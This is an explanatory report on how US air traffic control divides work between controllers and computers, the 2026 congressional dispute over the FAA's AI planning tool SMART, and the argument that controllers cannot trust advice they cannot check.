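# Public concern about automating air traffic control in the United States and the trust grounds behind it

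## How people and computers share air traffic control in the United States

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and moves them in good order between airports. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) provides this service. According to the FAA's *Air Traffic By the Numbers*, more than 14,000 controllers handle 44,360 flights on an average day, with about 5,500 aircraft in the air at the busiest times.

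Computers have long helped with air traffic control by tracking aircraft, distributing flight plans and warning when two aircraft are getting too close. Controllers, their union and many members of Congress have resisted proposals to give computers a larger role, most recently through planning software that uses artificial intelligence. Some of that resistance is about jobs and money, but much of it is about trust, because controllers are responsible for the aircraft and often cannot check a computer's advice before having to act on it. How serious this problem is depends partly on which tasks computers already do and which ones people still do.

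### Facilities and jobs

Controllers instruct pilots and are responsible for keeping their aircraft apart. Tower controllers manage the runways, the taxiways and the air immediately around an airport. Approach facilities, which controllers call TRACONs, are radar rooms that handle aircraft climbing away from an airport or descending toward it. En route centers cover most of the remaining airspace, including nearly all traffic at cruising altitude. Each center divides its airspace into sectors and assigns one controller or a small team to each. Sectors range from a few cubic miles near the busiest airports to more than 30,000 cubic miles at high altitude, according to Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?*

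The FAA counts 527 towers. In an older count, the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA, 2015), listed 253 towers that private companies staffed under an FAA program. The union also listed 21 en route centers, 20 in the continental states and one in Alaska, plus three facilities at San Juan, Honolulu and Guam that each combine the work of a center and an approach facility. The number of centers can reasonably be given as anything from 21 to 24, depending on how many of those three are included, and 22 is a common total.

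The FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* lists 25 stand-alone approach facilities, which in September 2025 had between 18 controllers and trainees (Tucson) and 204 (Southern California). By April 2026 the agency had roughly 11,000 fully certified controllers and another 4,000 in training. It concedes in the plan that mandatory overtime between 2023 and 2025 far exceeded reasonable use. The staff shortage is one reason more automation looks attractive.

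The FAA's *Section 1. Organizational Missions* defines the purpose of traffic management as balancing the demand for flights against the capacity of the system. Traffic managers do not normally talk to pilots. Every en route center has a traffic management unit, as do certain approach facilities. The Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, oversees all of these units. It began work in 1970 at FAA headquarters, according to NATCA's *Facility Spotlight* (2016). Under the FAA's *Section 2. Organizational Responsibilities*, the Command Center has the final say over any measure that affects more than one facility, while a local unit may adjust the flow of traffic within its own facility.

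The FAA lists the measures that traffic managers can use. A ground stop holds flights bound for a particular airport at their departure airports. A ground delay program gives them later takeoff times. Miles-in-trail sets a minimum distance between successive aircraft on the same route, and a reroute sends aircraft another way, usually around bad weather. Traffic managers make these decisions hours or minutes ahead. A poor decision usually causes delays or crowds too many aircraft into a sector, which the controller working that sector then has to handle.

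### How far apart aircraft must stay

Separation is the minimum distance, horizontal or vertical, that a controller must keep between aircraft. Only one of the two is required, so aircraft can cross paths if they are far enough apart in height, but aircraft at the same height must be kept apart horizontally.

The FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation*, in its handbook for controllers, requires aircraft to be at least 3 nautical miles apart horizontally in most approach airspace and 5 in most en route airspace. The minimum depends on how precisely the equipment can locate an aircraft. An approach facility that relies on a single radar uses 3 miles within 40 miles of the antenna and 5 miles beyond that. Some final approaches allow 2.5 miles if, among other conditions, landing aircraft spend no more than 50 seconds on the runway on average. Larger gaps apply behind big aircraft because of the turbulence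 they leave, and a small aircraft landing behind a heavy jet can need 6 miles. AVweb's *Close, but not Too Close* gives the vertical minimum as 1,000 feet in approach airspace and either 1,000 or 2,000 feet en route.

These distances are short at the speed of a jet. Two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each would close a 5-mile gap in 20 seconds. A controller therefore has to act well before aircraft reach the minimum, and a tool meant to help has to predict even further ahead.

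### One flight, gate to gate

Some hours before an airliner flies from Denver to Atlanta, the airline files a flight plan. FAA computers process the route, flag errors in it and send the details to the facilities along the way. Other software adds up the flights due into Atlanta and compares the total with the hourly landing rate that people have set for the airport. If thunderstorms cut that rate, traffic managers decide whether to hold flights on the ground, and a computer works out a new departure time for each one. Since September 2026, the FAA has also used SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), an AI-supported planning tool that forecasts where traffic will exceed capacity and recommends routes and departure times while the aircraft is still at the gate.

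At Denver, a tower controller passes the clearance to the pilots. Controllers then direct the aircraft along the taxiways and clear it for takeoff. Their displays combine radar with the positions aircraft broadcast, but they also watch the runways by eye. Scientific American reported in 2025 that some towers still use paper to track aircraft. The FAA plans to introduce electronic flight strips, among other tools.

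Once the aircraft is climbing, a controller at the Denver approach facility takes over. The aircraft appears on the screen as a symbol with its identity, height and speed beside it. A program called conflict alert projects the tracks of nearby aircraft a short way ahead and flashes a warning when two of them seem about to come too close. The controller decides whether and how to act on the warning, then gives any instruction by radio. Near the edge of the facility's airspace, the computer can start an electronic transfer of the flight to the first en route sector, where another controller accepts it.

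In the en route centers, a second program, called a conflict probe, predicts conflicts further ahead. According to the FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools*, it calculates where each aircraft will be from the flight plan, forecast winds, the performance of the aircraft type and the radar track, and then compares the paths. According to FAA glossary text in Angle of Attack's *Aircraft Conflict*, red marks two aircraft predicted to pass within 5 nautical miles of each other, yellow marks a predicted gap of between 5 and about 12 nautical miles, and blue marks a conflict between an aircraft and a reserved block of airspace.

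When the probe issues an alert, controllers evaluate it and work out a solution themselves, such as a more direct route or a change of height, taking into account the effect on surrounding traffic. They can then enter the idea as a trial plan to see whether it would set off new alerts. If a pilot has asked for a change and the trial plan shows no alerts, the FAA wants controllers to make every effort to grant it, unless it would probably cause trouble in another sector. In a trial plan, the computer checks a person's proposal, which is the reverse of the arrangement that worries controllers. The FAA does not allow controllers to substitute a calculated position for the radar position or to separate aircraft by looking at the probe's graphic display.

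As the flight nears Atlanta, arrival scheduling software gives it a time to cross a certain point, so that aircraft reach the airport at the rate traffic managers have set. The controller decides how to meet that time, by slowing the flight down or lengthening its path. An approach controller then lines the flight up with the runway and judges its distance from the aircraft ahead, and tower controllers clear it to land and direct it to its gate. A person has given, or at least approved, every instruction the pilots received from the ground.

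### Four stages and ten levels

Definitions of automation differ. The FAA's *Chapter 3 Automation* (2003), part of the agency's human factors standard, limits the term to a device or system that independently performs a function a human used to perform. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), written by a panel of experts at the FAA's request, also includes devices that take over only part of a function. The wider definition fits air traffic control better, since nearly every tool used on the flight from Denver did part of a job and left the rest to a person.

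In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a widely influential framework for describing such divisions of labor. They split a task into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A smoke alarm gathers and analyzes information and leaves the rest to the people in the building, while a sprinkler system does all four.

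To describe the degree, the three authors used a ten-level scale that goes back to earlier work by Sheridan. The National Research Council panel set out a version of it, which runs from low to high roughly as follows:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
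6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides and acts alone, and ignores the person.

The panel did not mean the numbers as measurements, so level 8 is not twice as automated as level 4. The largest practical change comes between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 and below, the computer cannot act until a person agrees, while at level 6 it acts unless a person objects in time.

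The ten levels suit choosing and acting better than handling information, so for information the panel looked for six features: filtering data, sending it to the people who need it, combining it into more useful quantities, estimating confidence in it, checking sensors against one another, and responding to users' requests. A highly automated system would have all six. US systems distribute and combine a great deal of information but seem weaker at estimating confidence in it. For example, when forecast winds are unavailable, the FAA tells controllers to keep using the conflict probe while recognising that its alerts may be affected, and the controllers have to judge by how much.

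Placing the current systems on the scale takes some judgement because most of the levels describe a computer that offers options, which several of these systems don't do.

| System | Gathering and analysing information | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight-data processing | High | Level 1, apart from routine steps such as offering a handoff | Automatic for routine data transfers |
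| Conflict alert | High | Level 1 | Controller |
| Conflict probe | High | Level 1, though it tests the controller's own ideas | Controller |
| Arrival scheduling | High | About level 4 for the order and times of arrival; level 1 for the maneuver | Controller |
| SMART | High | About level 4 for routes and departure times | Traffic managers, controllers and airlines |

US air traffic control uses a lot of automation to gather and analyse information but little to choose and carry out actions. Risk explains much of the difference. The National Research Council panel compared automated handoffs with automated clearances. The consequences are easy to predict when a computer passes an aircraft to the next controller, but when it sends an instruction to the aircraft, the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow the instruction incorrectly.

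On this basis, the National Research Council panel favored high automation of information everywhere, and high automation of decisions where little could go wrong. For tasks with more uncertainty and risk, it recommended that automation go no further than suggesting a preferred action, which is level 4. Its central premise was that a controller must be able to step in when software fails, and it worried that people who seldom made decisions would lose the awareness and skill to do so. The recommendation was based on expert judgement rather than a trial and is nearly thirty years old, but the tools in the table stay within its limit wherever the spacing of aircraft is at stake.

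SMART comes closest to the ceiling. The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* presents the tool as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems and states that controllers remain responsible for separation. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy gave a slightly different description while such a system was still in development. AVweb's *FAA Turns to AI To Ease ATC Strain* quotes him as expecting a controller to be notified, an hour and a half or two hours before a conflict, that a slight change to one aircraft's path would prevent it. This would also be level 4, but the advice would go to a controller and might concern an aircraft already in flight. The difference matters for the argument about trust because a planner with an aircraft at the gate has more time to question a recommendation.

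Michael McCormick, who coordinates the air traffic management program at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, said that an FAA system that would use AI to predict conflicts and recommend solutions to controllers was still years from testing (Eadicicco, 2025, *America is grappling with an air traffic controller shortage. Can AI help?*). SMART went into use ten months later, but the FAA says it works before departure and does not handle the separation of aircraft.

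### An operator that is also the regulator

The FAA runs air traffic control and also regulates aviation safety. In its workforce plan, it describes its mission as running an aerospace system that leads the world in safety and efficiency, and helping air travel keep growing. Those aims can conflict when the agency introduces a new tool. The FAA's fact sheet on SMART is plainly promotional. In it, the agency sets a goal of zero delays at the start of the day and promises room for new airlines and cargo operators. The workforce plan is somewhat promotional too, and in it the FAA complains that it still has no automated tool for scheduling controllers' shifts. Yet the FAA also forbids controllers to rely on a predicted position in place of a radar one, and it commissioned the panel that advised against letting computers make the riskier decisions.

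Britain separates running air traffic control from regulating its safety. NATS, the company that runs it, has been testing an AI system called Aimee at Heathrow Airport. According to Scientific American, the Civil Aviation Authority would decide whether to let the system take on more functions once it had been proved safe. In the United States, the Air Traffic Organization, which runs the control service, and the safety staff who oversee it both belong to the FAA and answer to the same administrator. An FAA statement in favor of a tool may therefore come from the people who want to use it rather than those who must judge whether it is safe.

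## The 2026 dispute over the FAA's planning tool, and what opinion polls show

The FAA put SMART into use on September 21, 2026. Within a month, more than two dozen members of Congress had asked the agency to stop using it, and Democrats on the House transportation committee had asked for an audit. SMART plans traffic and does not keep aircraft apart, so its mistakes should be less dangerous than a controller's. The dispute still illustrates what people want to know before they trust a computer's advice about aircraft. Critics asked how the FAA had tested the software, whether it had trained the people who would use it, and who would be responsible for a mistake. They said much less about whether traffic managers would have time to check each recommendation.

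### How a recommendation reaches a flight

SMART draws on about 200 streams of data. *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) lists weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing among them. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, the Boston company that built the software, also named turbulence, winds and runway closures. The software uses this information to forecast congestion and suggest ways around it, updating its forecasts during the day as new data comes in.

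Planning around thunderstorms is one task the FAA hopes SMART will improve. The agency now closes the airspace around storms in large rectangular blocks, according to *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026). Storms are irregular in shape and often leave corridors that aircraft could safely use. A better forecast of a storm's shape and movement could let planners keep those corridors open. The FAA credits SMART's recommendations with cutting 42 minutes from one flight between Tampa and Dallas.

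The software cannot change a route by itself. Specialists at the SMART center in Washington review its output and send recommendations to the Command Center, which passes them to the facilities responsible for the airspace. Each facility can accept or reject them. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, accepted reroutes then go to the airlines, which can also refuse them. A reroute would reach an airline dispatcher, who plans flights and supports them alongside the pilots.

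Reporters disagree about who decides at the local facility. Pope names local managers, while the Atlanta Journal-Constitution names controllers. Managers seem more likely, since FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* also names the facility's leadership, and Buckendorf says his company made the tool for traffic managers. If managers do decide, the advice goes to people who usually have some time to question it.

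Having several people approve a reroute protects passengers only if they can notice different errors. The specialists in Washington work from SMART's own data, so they would probably catch an absurd route more easily than a plausible but wrong forecast. A local manager may know that one sector is struggling that afternoon, and a dispatcher knows how much fuel the aircraft carries. But each of them might approve a recommendation because the previous person did.

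Duffy said in November that SMART had no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems that run the radar displays of approach and en route controllers (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). If he is right, a fault in SMART cannot blank a screen or silence a conflict alert, but it could still make a controller's work harder. For example, if the software wrongly predicts that a gap between two storms will stay open and planners send twenty flights toward it, the controller who works that sector has to reroute all of them.

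Officials have not always kept planning and separation distinct. FedScoop described SMART as a tool for reducing delays and cancellations rather than for improving safety, but the FAA writes in its fact sheet that SMART helps controllers keep aircraft safely separated. Duffy also made the distinction less clear in April when he spoke of notifying controllers up to two hours before a conflict, a remark that AeroXplorer's *The US Is Building an AI Brain for Its Skies* reported too. People who took these statements literally had some reason to think that the FAA was automating part of the controller's job.

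### The contract and the airlines' doubts

Palantir, Thales and Air Space Intelligence competed to build the system. In June the FAA gave Air Space Intelligence a 12-year, $875 million contract, AVweb reported. The contract also covers a larger system, Flow Management Data and Services, which will replace the FAA's current software for managing traffic flow. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford later told Congress that the agency had picked SMART as a part it could test with airlines while the rest was still in development.

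The company already had a tool similar to SMART, called Flyways AI, which dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers use. Their use of it is some evidence that the method works. However, a tool for one airline can concentrate on that airline's flights, while the FAA has to consider every airline's flights together, along with the controllers who will handle them.

The FAA planned to have SMART running about three months after awarding the contract. Steve Fulton, an FAA adviser, said in June that airlines and other operators were telling the agency it was "going too fast," according to Jalopnik's *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues*. He called this an unusual complaint for the industry. However, the FAA planned to limit the tool to traffic above 24,000 feet at first.

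The complaints continued until the week before the launch. Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026), an account of Politico's reporting, describes roughly three months of near-weekly meetings between the FAA and the airlines. Afterward, the airlines still did not know whether controllers would use the AI, whether to train their own staff on it, or whether they could opt out. They also feared that the FAA would use the tool to cancel or reschedule flights to relieve bottlenecks.

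The airlines were worried about losing control of their schedules as well as about bad advice. Bedford had given them grounds for the scheduling worry at a Senate hearing earlier in the year, when he said the FAA needed to manage traffic itself instead of letting airlines "simply schedule however they want," according to WBOI's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). Their alarm eased once officials told them that the FAA would use SMART only in a limited way at first.

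The airlines were publicly enthusiastic. Chris Sununu, head of the trade association Airlines for America, welcomed the contract in the FAA's own announcement and called the program "an encouraging step forward." United Airlines' chief executive, Scott Kirby, said SMART could do more about delays and cancellations than anything in decades, if it worked as the company thought it could, according to Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*. Airlines benefit from shorter flights and fewer delays, and their right to refuse a reroute limits their risk. Their support is good evidence that they expect the tool to be useful, but they do not have to manage the resulting traffic.

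### The September launch

The FAA began with flights at the three main airports around Washington: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. Duffy promised a slow rollout and told travelers not to expect much difference by Christmas. Bedford had said a 90-day test would come before any wider use.

NATCA said it could not speak to SMART's effect on controllers because it had taken no part in designing, testing or implementing the tool. The union neither endorsed SMART nor called it unsafe. In November it repeated this position to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution and added that new technology should complement controllers' experience and judgment without replacing them.

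Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat whose district includes Reagan National, went much further. On the day of the launch, he demanded that the FAA suspend SMART until it had established that the tool was safe, and accused the agency of using his constituents as guinea pigs. He said he had learned that day that the FAA had neither consulted controllers on the design nor trained them before the launch. A later conversation with Bedford eased some of his worries, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, but he still helped lead the October letter asking for a pause.

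NATCA and Beyer agree that controllers had no say in the design. Controllers could have contributed even though SMART is for traffic managers, because they handle the traffic that the plans produce and know which reroutes look sensible on a map but cause trouble in practice. The FAA relies on human judgment as its main safeguard. Rebecca Guy, the agency's chief technology officer, told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that a human takes part at every step. People can only provide that safeguard if they know when the software is likely to be wrong, which they learn from testing it, from training or from long experience.

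Buckendorf argued the opposite, telling KUNR that the software does the calculations and the traffic manager remains "the decider." He compared SMART to help in a chess game that lets a player see four or five moves ahead, and said traffic managers often have better predictive software on their phones than at work. He thought much of the skepticism came from people who did not know how the tool worked, and he invited critics to come and look at it. He may well be right, but the lawmakers were asking the FAA to explain how the tool worked.

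Former FAA employees had mixed opinions of SMART. Dave Riley, who retired in 2020 after more than 20 years at the agency, told KUNR that the tool was a step in the right direction. He did not fear that it would run out of control, since controllers would still separate aircraft, but he complained that the FAA was overselling a tool that would do little about the staff shortage. Mike O'Donnell, a former senior official, was more worried about safety. Ortutay and Funk report that he wanted the FAA to have a way to verify SMART's output before it reached controllers, and that he warned against trusting the system until it had proved itself repeatedly.

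That proof will have to come mostly from the United States, because the FAA cannot point to years of safe use abroad, as it might with a new radar. Michael McCormick of Embry-Riddle told Ortutay and Funk that no other country has a working tool like SMART. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, is still testing one.

Jim Starnes, a Delta dispatcher who speaks for a union of more than 2,000 dispatchers, said SMART's impact "remains to be seen" because so few people had used it. His union was also concerned about protecting its members' role.

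### The questions lawmakers asked in October

On October 9, House Democrats asked Duffy and Bedford to pause the tool. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), they objected to holding the trial in Washington, where 67 people died in January 2025 when a military helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National. The Democrats had seen no report on the tool's safety or testing. They also wrote that, according to several unnamed sources, the FAA had told some frontline safety workers about SMART only days before the launch and had not told others at all.

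Many of the lawmakers' questions concerned paperwork that should already have existed. They asked whether the FAA had formally decided that SMART was ready for service, who had made that decision, whether anyone had signed a safety risk assessment, and whether the agency had skipped any steps to meet the September 21 date. They also asked whether the FAA regarded SMART as "high-impact" AI, a category for which federal rules require testing in advance. An agency that had followed its usual process could have answered much of this by handing over documents. In late November, lawmakers were still complaining that they had received nothing substantive, and outsiders could not tell whether the FAA had skipped the work.

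The lawmakers also asked which AI models SMART uses and how accurate they are in severe weather, with incomplete data or during an outage. Traffic managers most need help when storms are moving quickly, which is also when forecasts are most likely to be wrong, so average accuracy over ordinary days would not answer the question.

They also asked how much weight staff should give a recommendation, whether they could overrule it after local managers had accepted it, and how the FAA would record their decisions. A right to refuse can be weak in practice if a traffic manager has to justify every refusal in writing but not acceptances, because accepting is then easier, especially on a busy shift.

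The lawmakers also mentioned automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. They argued that overworked staff would be especially prone to it. They feared too much trust, whereas NATCA had declined to vouch for a tool it knew too little about. The two concerns are compatible, because someone who does not know how reliable a tool is may follow bad advice or reject good advice. More information about the tool's record would help with both.

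Four days later, most of the Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine SMART. They wanted the office to review how the FAA was handling safety risks and what measures it was using to judge performance. They worried that the software might interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information."

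Hallucination, which usually means that a chatbot or similar system invents facts and presents them as true, may be the wrong concern here. A Reuters report on CNA describes SMART as using predictive analytics, and Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI." If those descriptions are accurate, the likelier failure is an ordinary bad forecast, such as a storm arriving 40 minutes earlier than predicted, which can be just as hard to spot beforehand. The lawmakers sensibly asked which models the software contains, since the answer would help show which kind of error to look for.

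### Nationwide use after 50 days

Rather than pause, the FAA extended SMART in October to the regions around Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville, and on November 10, the 50th day of the planned 90, to the airspace of all 22 en route centers. Pope and AVweb noted that the agency did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training when it announced the expansion.

It did report that SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. Pope places these flights in the Washington area, but the Tampa–Dallas flight and the October expansion suggest that the total included other regions. A little later, Guy put the number at more than 200 nationally.

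Those averages add up to about 30 hours of flying time and 14,000 gallons of fuel. The United States handles more than two million flights in 50 days, so SMART had helped reroute roughly one in 12,000 of them. A low number is natural for a limited trial, but it made a rare fault unlikely to show up. If one recommendation in 500 were seriously wrong, a trial with 180 reroutes would probably have produced no example.

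The time savings are estimates as well. Nobody can observe how long a rerouted flight would have taken on its original route, so the estimate depends on assumptions about wind, weather and delays. The average covers only the flights that SMART helped reroute. To judge the benefit to the whole system, the FAA would need to know whether those flights delayed others by moving into airspace that was already busy.

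Delta told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that FAA facilities around Atlanta had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, or 86 percent. It also said that 29 of its flights in Atlanta had taken SMART's reroutes around weather on November 4. According to Guy, one reroute saved an hour.

An acceptance rate of 86 percent shows that local staff were willing to use the advice and did not approve all of it automatically, but it does not show that the advice was good. Suppose eight of the 58 recommendations were bad. Managers who recognized and rejected all eight would have accepted the other 50. Managers who recognized none of them, and turned down eight good recommendations because they were busy, would also have accepted 50, and the eight bad reroutes would have gone ahead.

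The facilities' acceptance rate will also make the software look better than it is if the specialists in Washington and the Command Center staff discard the worst suggestions first. A more useful test would compare SMART's forecasts with the weather and traffic that followed, including the times when it failed to predict a problem. It would also check whether the managers were right to reject the eight recommendations.

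### The November 13 ground stop

Three days after the expansion, the FAA stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. Duffy said more than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the order came. Airlines canceled over 18,000 flights, according to AVweb's *Duffy to Testify Before Senate on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). Many people wondered whether the new AI system had caused the stop, because it had just been expanded nationwide.

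The FAA ruled out any role for SMART. Duffy said the same evening that SMART could not possibly have affected what happened, because it had no connection to the controllers' systems. Air Space Intelligence also denied any link. Investigators had not yet established the underlying cause, so Duffy's confidence was based on how the systems were built.

Bedford gave a fuller explanation at a House hearing on December 1, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*. He traced the failure to El Dorado, Arkansas, where a technician from the contractor L3Harris was installing communications equipment. A first attempt on October 21 had failed. When the technician returned on November 13, an unnoticed fault in a fiber-optic line kept a router from working properly. He forced the change through, which set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line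 and shut down the network.

L3Harris gave a somewhat different account, saying that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent upgrade of the line had made the problem worse. Neither account involves SMART. L3Harris would have gained from blaming someone else's software, so its statement is useful support for the FAA on this point.

The FAA's first explanation of the rest of the failure was less complete. That night, Duffy said that older equipment had failed to work properly while recently installed digital equipment kept running. In Bedford's later account, the failure began with an attempt to install new equipment under the modernization program. The ground stop is therefore not evidence against SMART's advice, but it is a reason for caution about how the FAA introduces new technology in general.

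### The November letter and the December hearing

Twenty-four House Democrats, led by Rick Larsen of Washington, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, wrote to Bedford on November 24. They criticized the expansion of what they considered a largely untested system and asked for the data the FAA had used to validate it. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) and MeriTalk reported that the lawmakers also asked how the agency was measuring the reliability of SMART's recommendations and what would keep air traffic control running if the software failed. They set a deadline of November 30.

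In the same letter, the lawmakers pointed to reports of possible retaliation by the FAA against staff who had questioned whether such a fast rollout was safe. The agency declined to comment to Reuters and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly. The allegation is second-hand, but if true, it weakens the FAA's other assurances, because the employees who use a new tool are usually the first to notice its faults and will report fewer of them if they expect punishment.

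Bedford defended the expansion at the December 1 hearing. According to MeriTalk, he said airlines and others in the industry had asked to try SMART on routes outside the Washington region. The FAA was validating the tool with airlines to help them find better routes for the flight plans they submit. He said SMART ran separately from the systems in towers and en route centers, and that the FAA had assigned a safety officer to the project.

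The FAA has reasonable grounds for testing more widely. An autumn trial around Washington reveals little about how the tool handles Florida thunderstorms or Rocky Mountain winds, and more flights produce more data. People can also refuse any recommendation that looks wrong. But Bedford had earlier described the 90 days as a step to complete before wider use, and Duffy had promised to go slowly. If the FAA now regards nationwide use as part of the test, it needs to have decided what results would make it stop.

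Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, pressed Bedford for the benchmarks that would show whether SMART had been ready to expand. Bedford named no specific benchmark and talked about the safety officer and SMART's separation from controllers' systems. Those safeguards are relevant to how much harm a bad recommendation could do, but they don't indicate how often SMART makes one.

Bedford also described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed and forced 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find a way around it. The story illustrates why the FAA wants a better planning tool, but it is weak evidence that SMART is one, because he described only what the software could have done.

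Larsen doubted the assurance that SMART is not used for moment-to-moment control of aircraft and leaves controllers' procedures unchanged. If that were true, he said, labor groups would be saying the same, and "we are hearing the opposite." NATCA's public statements in September and November were more guarded than Larsen's account. The union had said it could not judge the effect on controllers, so it neither supported nor contradicted the FAA.

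All the lawmakers behind these letters were Democrats criticizing a Republican administration, so some of the dispute is probably ordinary politics. But their questions about test results and training would be reasonable under any administration. The questions will be harder to put off in 2027, because Democrats take control of the House then and Larsen is in line to become chairman of the committee. The original 90-day period ends on December 20.

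### What a poll on air safety shows

Both sides have made claims about public confidence. In the November letter, Larsen's group wrote that Americans' faith in the aviation system was "shaken" and that the handling of SMART could damage it further. Buckendorf acknowledged that people were afraid of AI in air traffic control, but said much of the fear came from misunderstanding what the tool does.

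The Associated Press and the research organization NORC polled US adults about air safety in February 2025, after the collision near Reagan National. According to ABC News' *Jobs cut at the FAA helped support air safety, a union says*, 64 percent considered plane travel very or somewhat safe, down from 71 percent in 2024. The share who considered it very or somewhat unsafe rose from 12 percent to about 20 percent.

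If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, a common size for a national survey, chance alone could produce a gap of around four points. A seven-point fall would probably reflect a real but modest change. Nearly two-thirds of adults still thought flying was safe when polled within weeks of the deadliest US air disaster in almost 25 years.

The AP-NORC results date from 19 months before SMART launched and concern flying in general. People who felt less safe may have been thinking of military helicopters, tired controllers or the dismissals at the FAA that month. Some might have welcomed more automation for those reasons. A fall in confidence in flying is therefore not evidence that the public distrusts computers in air traffic control.

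General worry about AI doesn't reliably show what people think about automating air traffic control. A person may object to a computer giving instructions to pilots but not to one that suggests a better route before takeoff. Pollsters would have to ask about these uses separately and make clear whether a person could still refuse the computer's advice.

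## The argument that controllers cannot trust advice they cannot check

Controllers can follow a computer's advice without trusting it, or trust the computer and still prefer their own solution. People debating automation often don't distinguish between trusting a computer and following its advice.

Trust is a person's expectation that a system will perform well when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance means acting on the system's output, with or without that expectation. A controller with no time to think may rely on a computer's advice without trusting it, for example by turning an aircraft while doubting that the turn is necessary.

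An advisory is a recommendation that a person is free to reject. Accepting one means judging it good enough to use, which does not always lead to relying on it. *Controller Response to Conflict Resolution Advisory Prototype* (Cardosi, Warner and colleagues, 1992) reports a test of software that suggested how to resolve predicted conflicts between aircraft. In the first week, three controllers could use or ignore the suggestions, and they issued the suggested maneuver only 16 times in 16 hours of simulated traffic. To get more data, the researchers told three other controllers in the second week to read each suggestion aloud and say whether it was acceptable. These controllers still did not have to use the suggestions they accepted.

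Checking an advisory means establishing, before acting on it, that it is safe and sensible. People can do this without an explanation of why the system made the recommendation. In the 1992 experiment, a message was little more than a call sign and a code such as "R30", for a right turn of 30 degrees, but the controllers could compare the turn with the traffic on their screens. Even with an explanation, people can still be unable to check the advice. If a computer recommends a route because it avoids a storm, the planner knows the reason but still doesn't know whether the storm will be where the computer predicts.

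### The six steps

The argument against advice that controllers cannot check has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The controller answers for separation.
2. Someone who answers for a decision needs grounds for it.
3. The grounds for following an advisory are either a check of that advisory or a proven record of good advice.
4. Time and complexity often rule out checking.
5. A record is hard to build for rare dangers.
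6. So the controller often lacks grounds to follow the advisory.

The argument is about what controllers can know, so it could apply even to excellent software. A new tool might give perfect advice on its first day, but the controllers using it would have no way to tell.

### Who answers when the advice is wrong

Controllers must put separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts before everything else, according to *Chapter 2. General Control* of the FAA's controller handbook (Order 7110.65). A controller who knows that an aircraft is dangerously close to another must make sure someone warns the pilot, even if a colleague is responsible for the flight, and may not assume the colleague has noticed. Under the FAA's *Section 1. Introduction*, controllers are to use their best judgment in situations the handbook does not cover.

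The FAA also tells controllers to prefer automated procedures to manual ones when workload, communications and equipment allow. In the FAA's example, a controller enters a route that includes the point where a turning aircraft will rejoin its planned path. This updates the computer with a decision the controller has made and has little to do with taking advice from it.

When a controller's mistake injures someone, the victim sues the government. According to McAllister (2015), the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 offers the only compensation for victims of aviation accidents caused by government negligence. Controllers who work for the FAA therefore don't normally pay damages themselves.

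The Act exempts many government decisions from liability. Mahoney (2025) explains that the government is immune for its policy choices, even poor ones that kill people, but can be liable when a controller breaks a specific mandatory rule. In *Alinsky v. United States* (2005), for example, a federal appeals court found the FAA immune for its decision to contract out control services to save money, although the private controller was inexperienced. vLex's *Section 10.52 Air Traffic Controller Liability* (2016) goes further and places controllers' acts and omissions entirely outside this immunity. The law firm Fox Rothschild lists modernization strategies among the decisions that courts may protect.

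If a computer gives bad advice, the FAA's decision to buy and introduce the tool might be immune, but the government could still be liable because a controller followed the advice and broke a separation rule. McAllister expects that more automation may bring more of the FAA's conduct under the Act's exceptions. The government would pay any damages, but the trial would be about what the controller did, and the controller could also face an internal investigation, retraining or discipline.

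The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) wants to shift some responsibility away from controllers as automation increases and their ability to intervene declines. *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025), a working paper for IFATCA's annual conference, sets out policies under which controllers would not be held responsible for incidents that resulted from inaccurate data they could not verify, or for a loss of separation that resulted from an automated system's advice. The federation also wants controllers to be free not to use an AI tool until it is clear who is liable.

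IFATCA assumes that a controller who rejects a recommendation, convinced that it is wrong, would almost certainly take the blame if the aircraft then came too close. Controllers who expect this have a reason to follow advice regardless of its quality.

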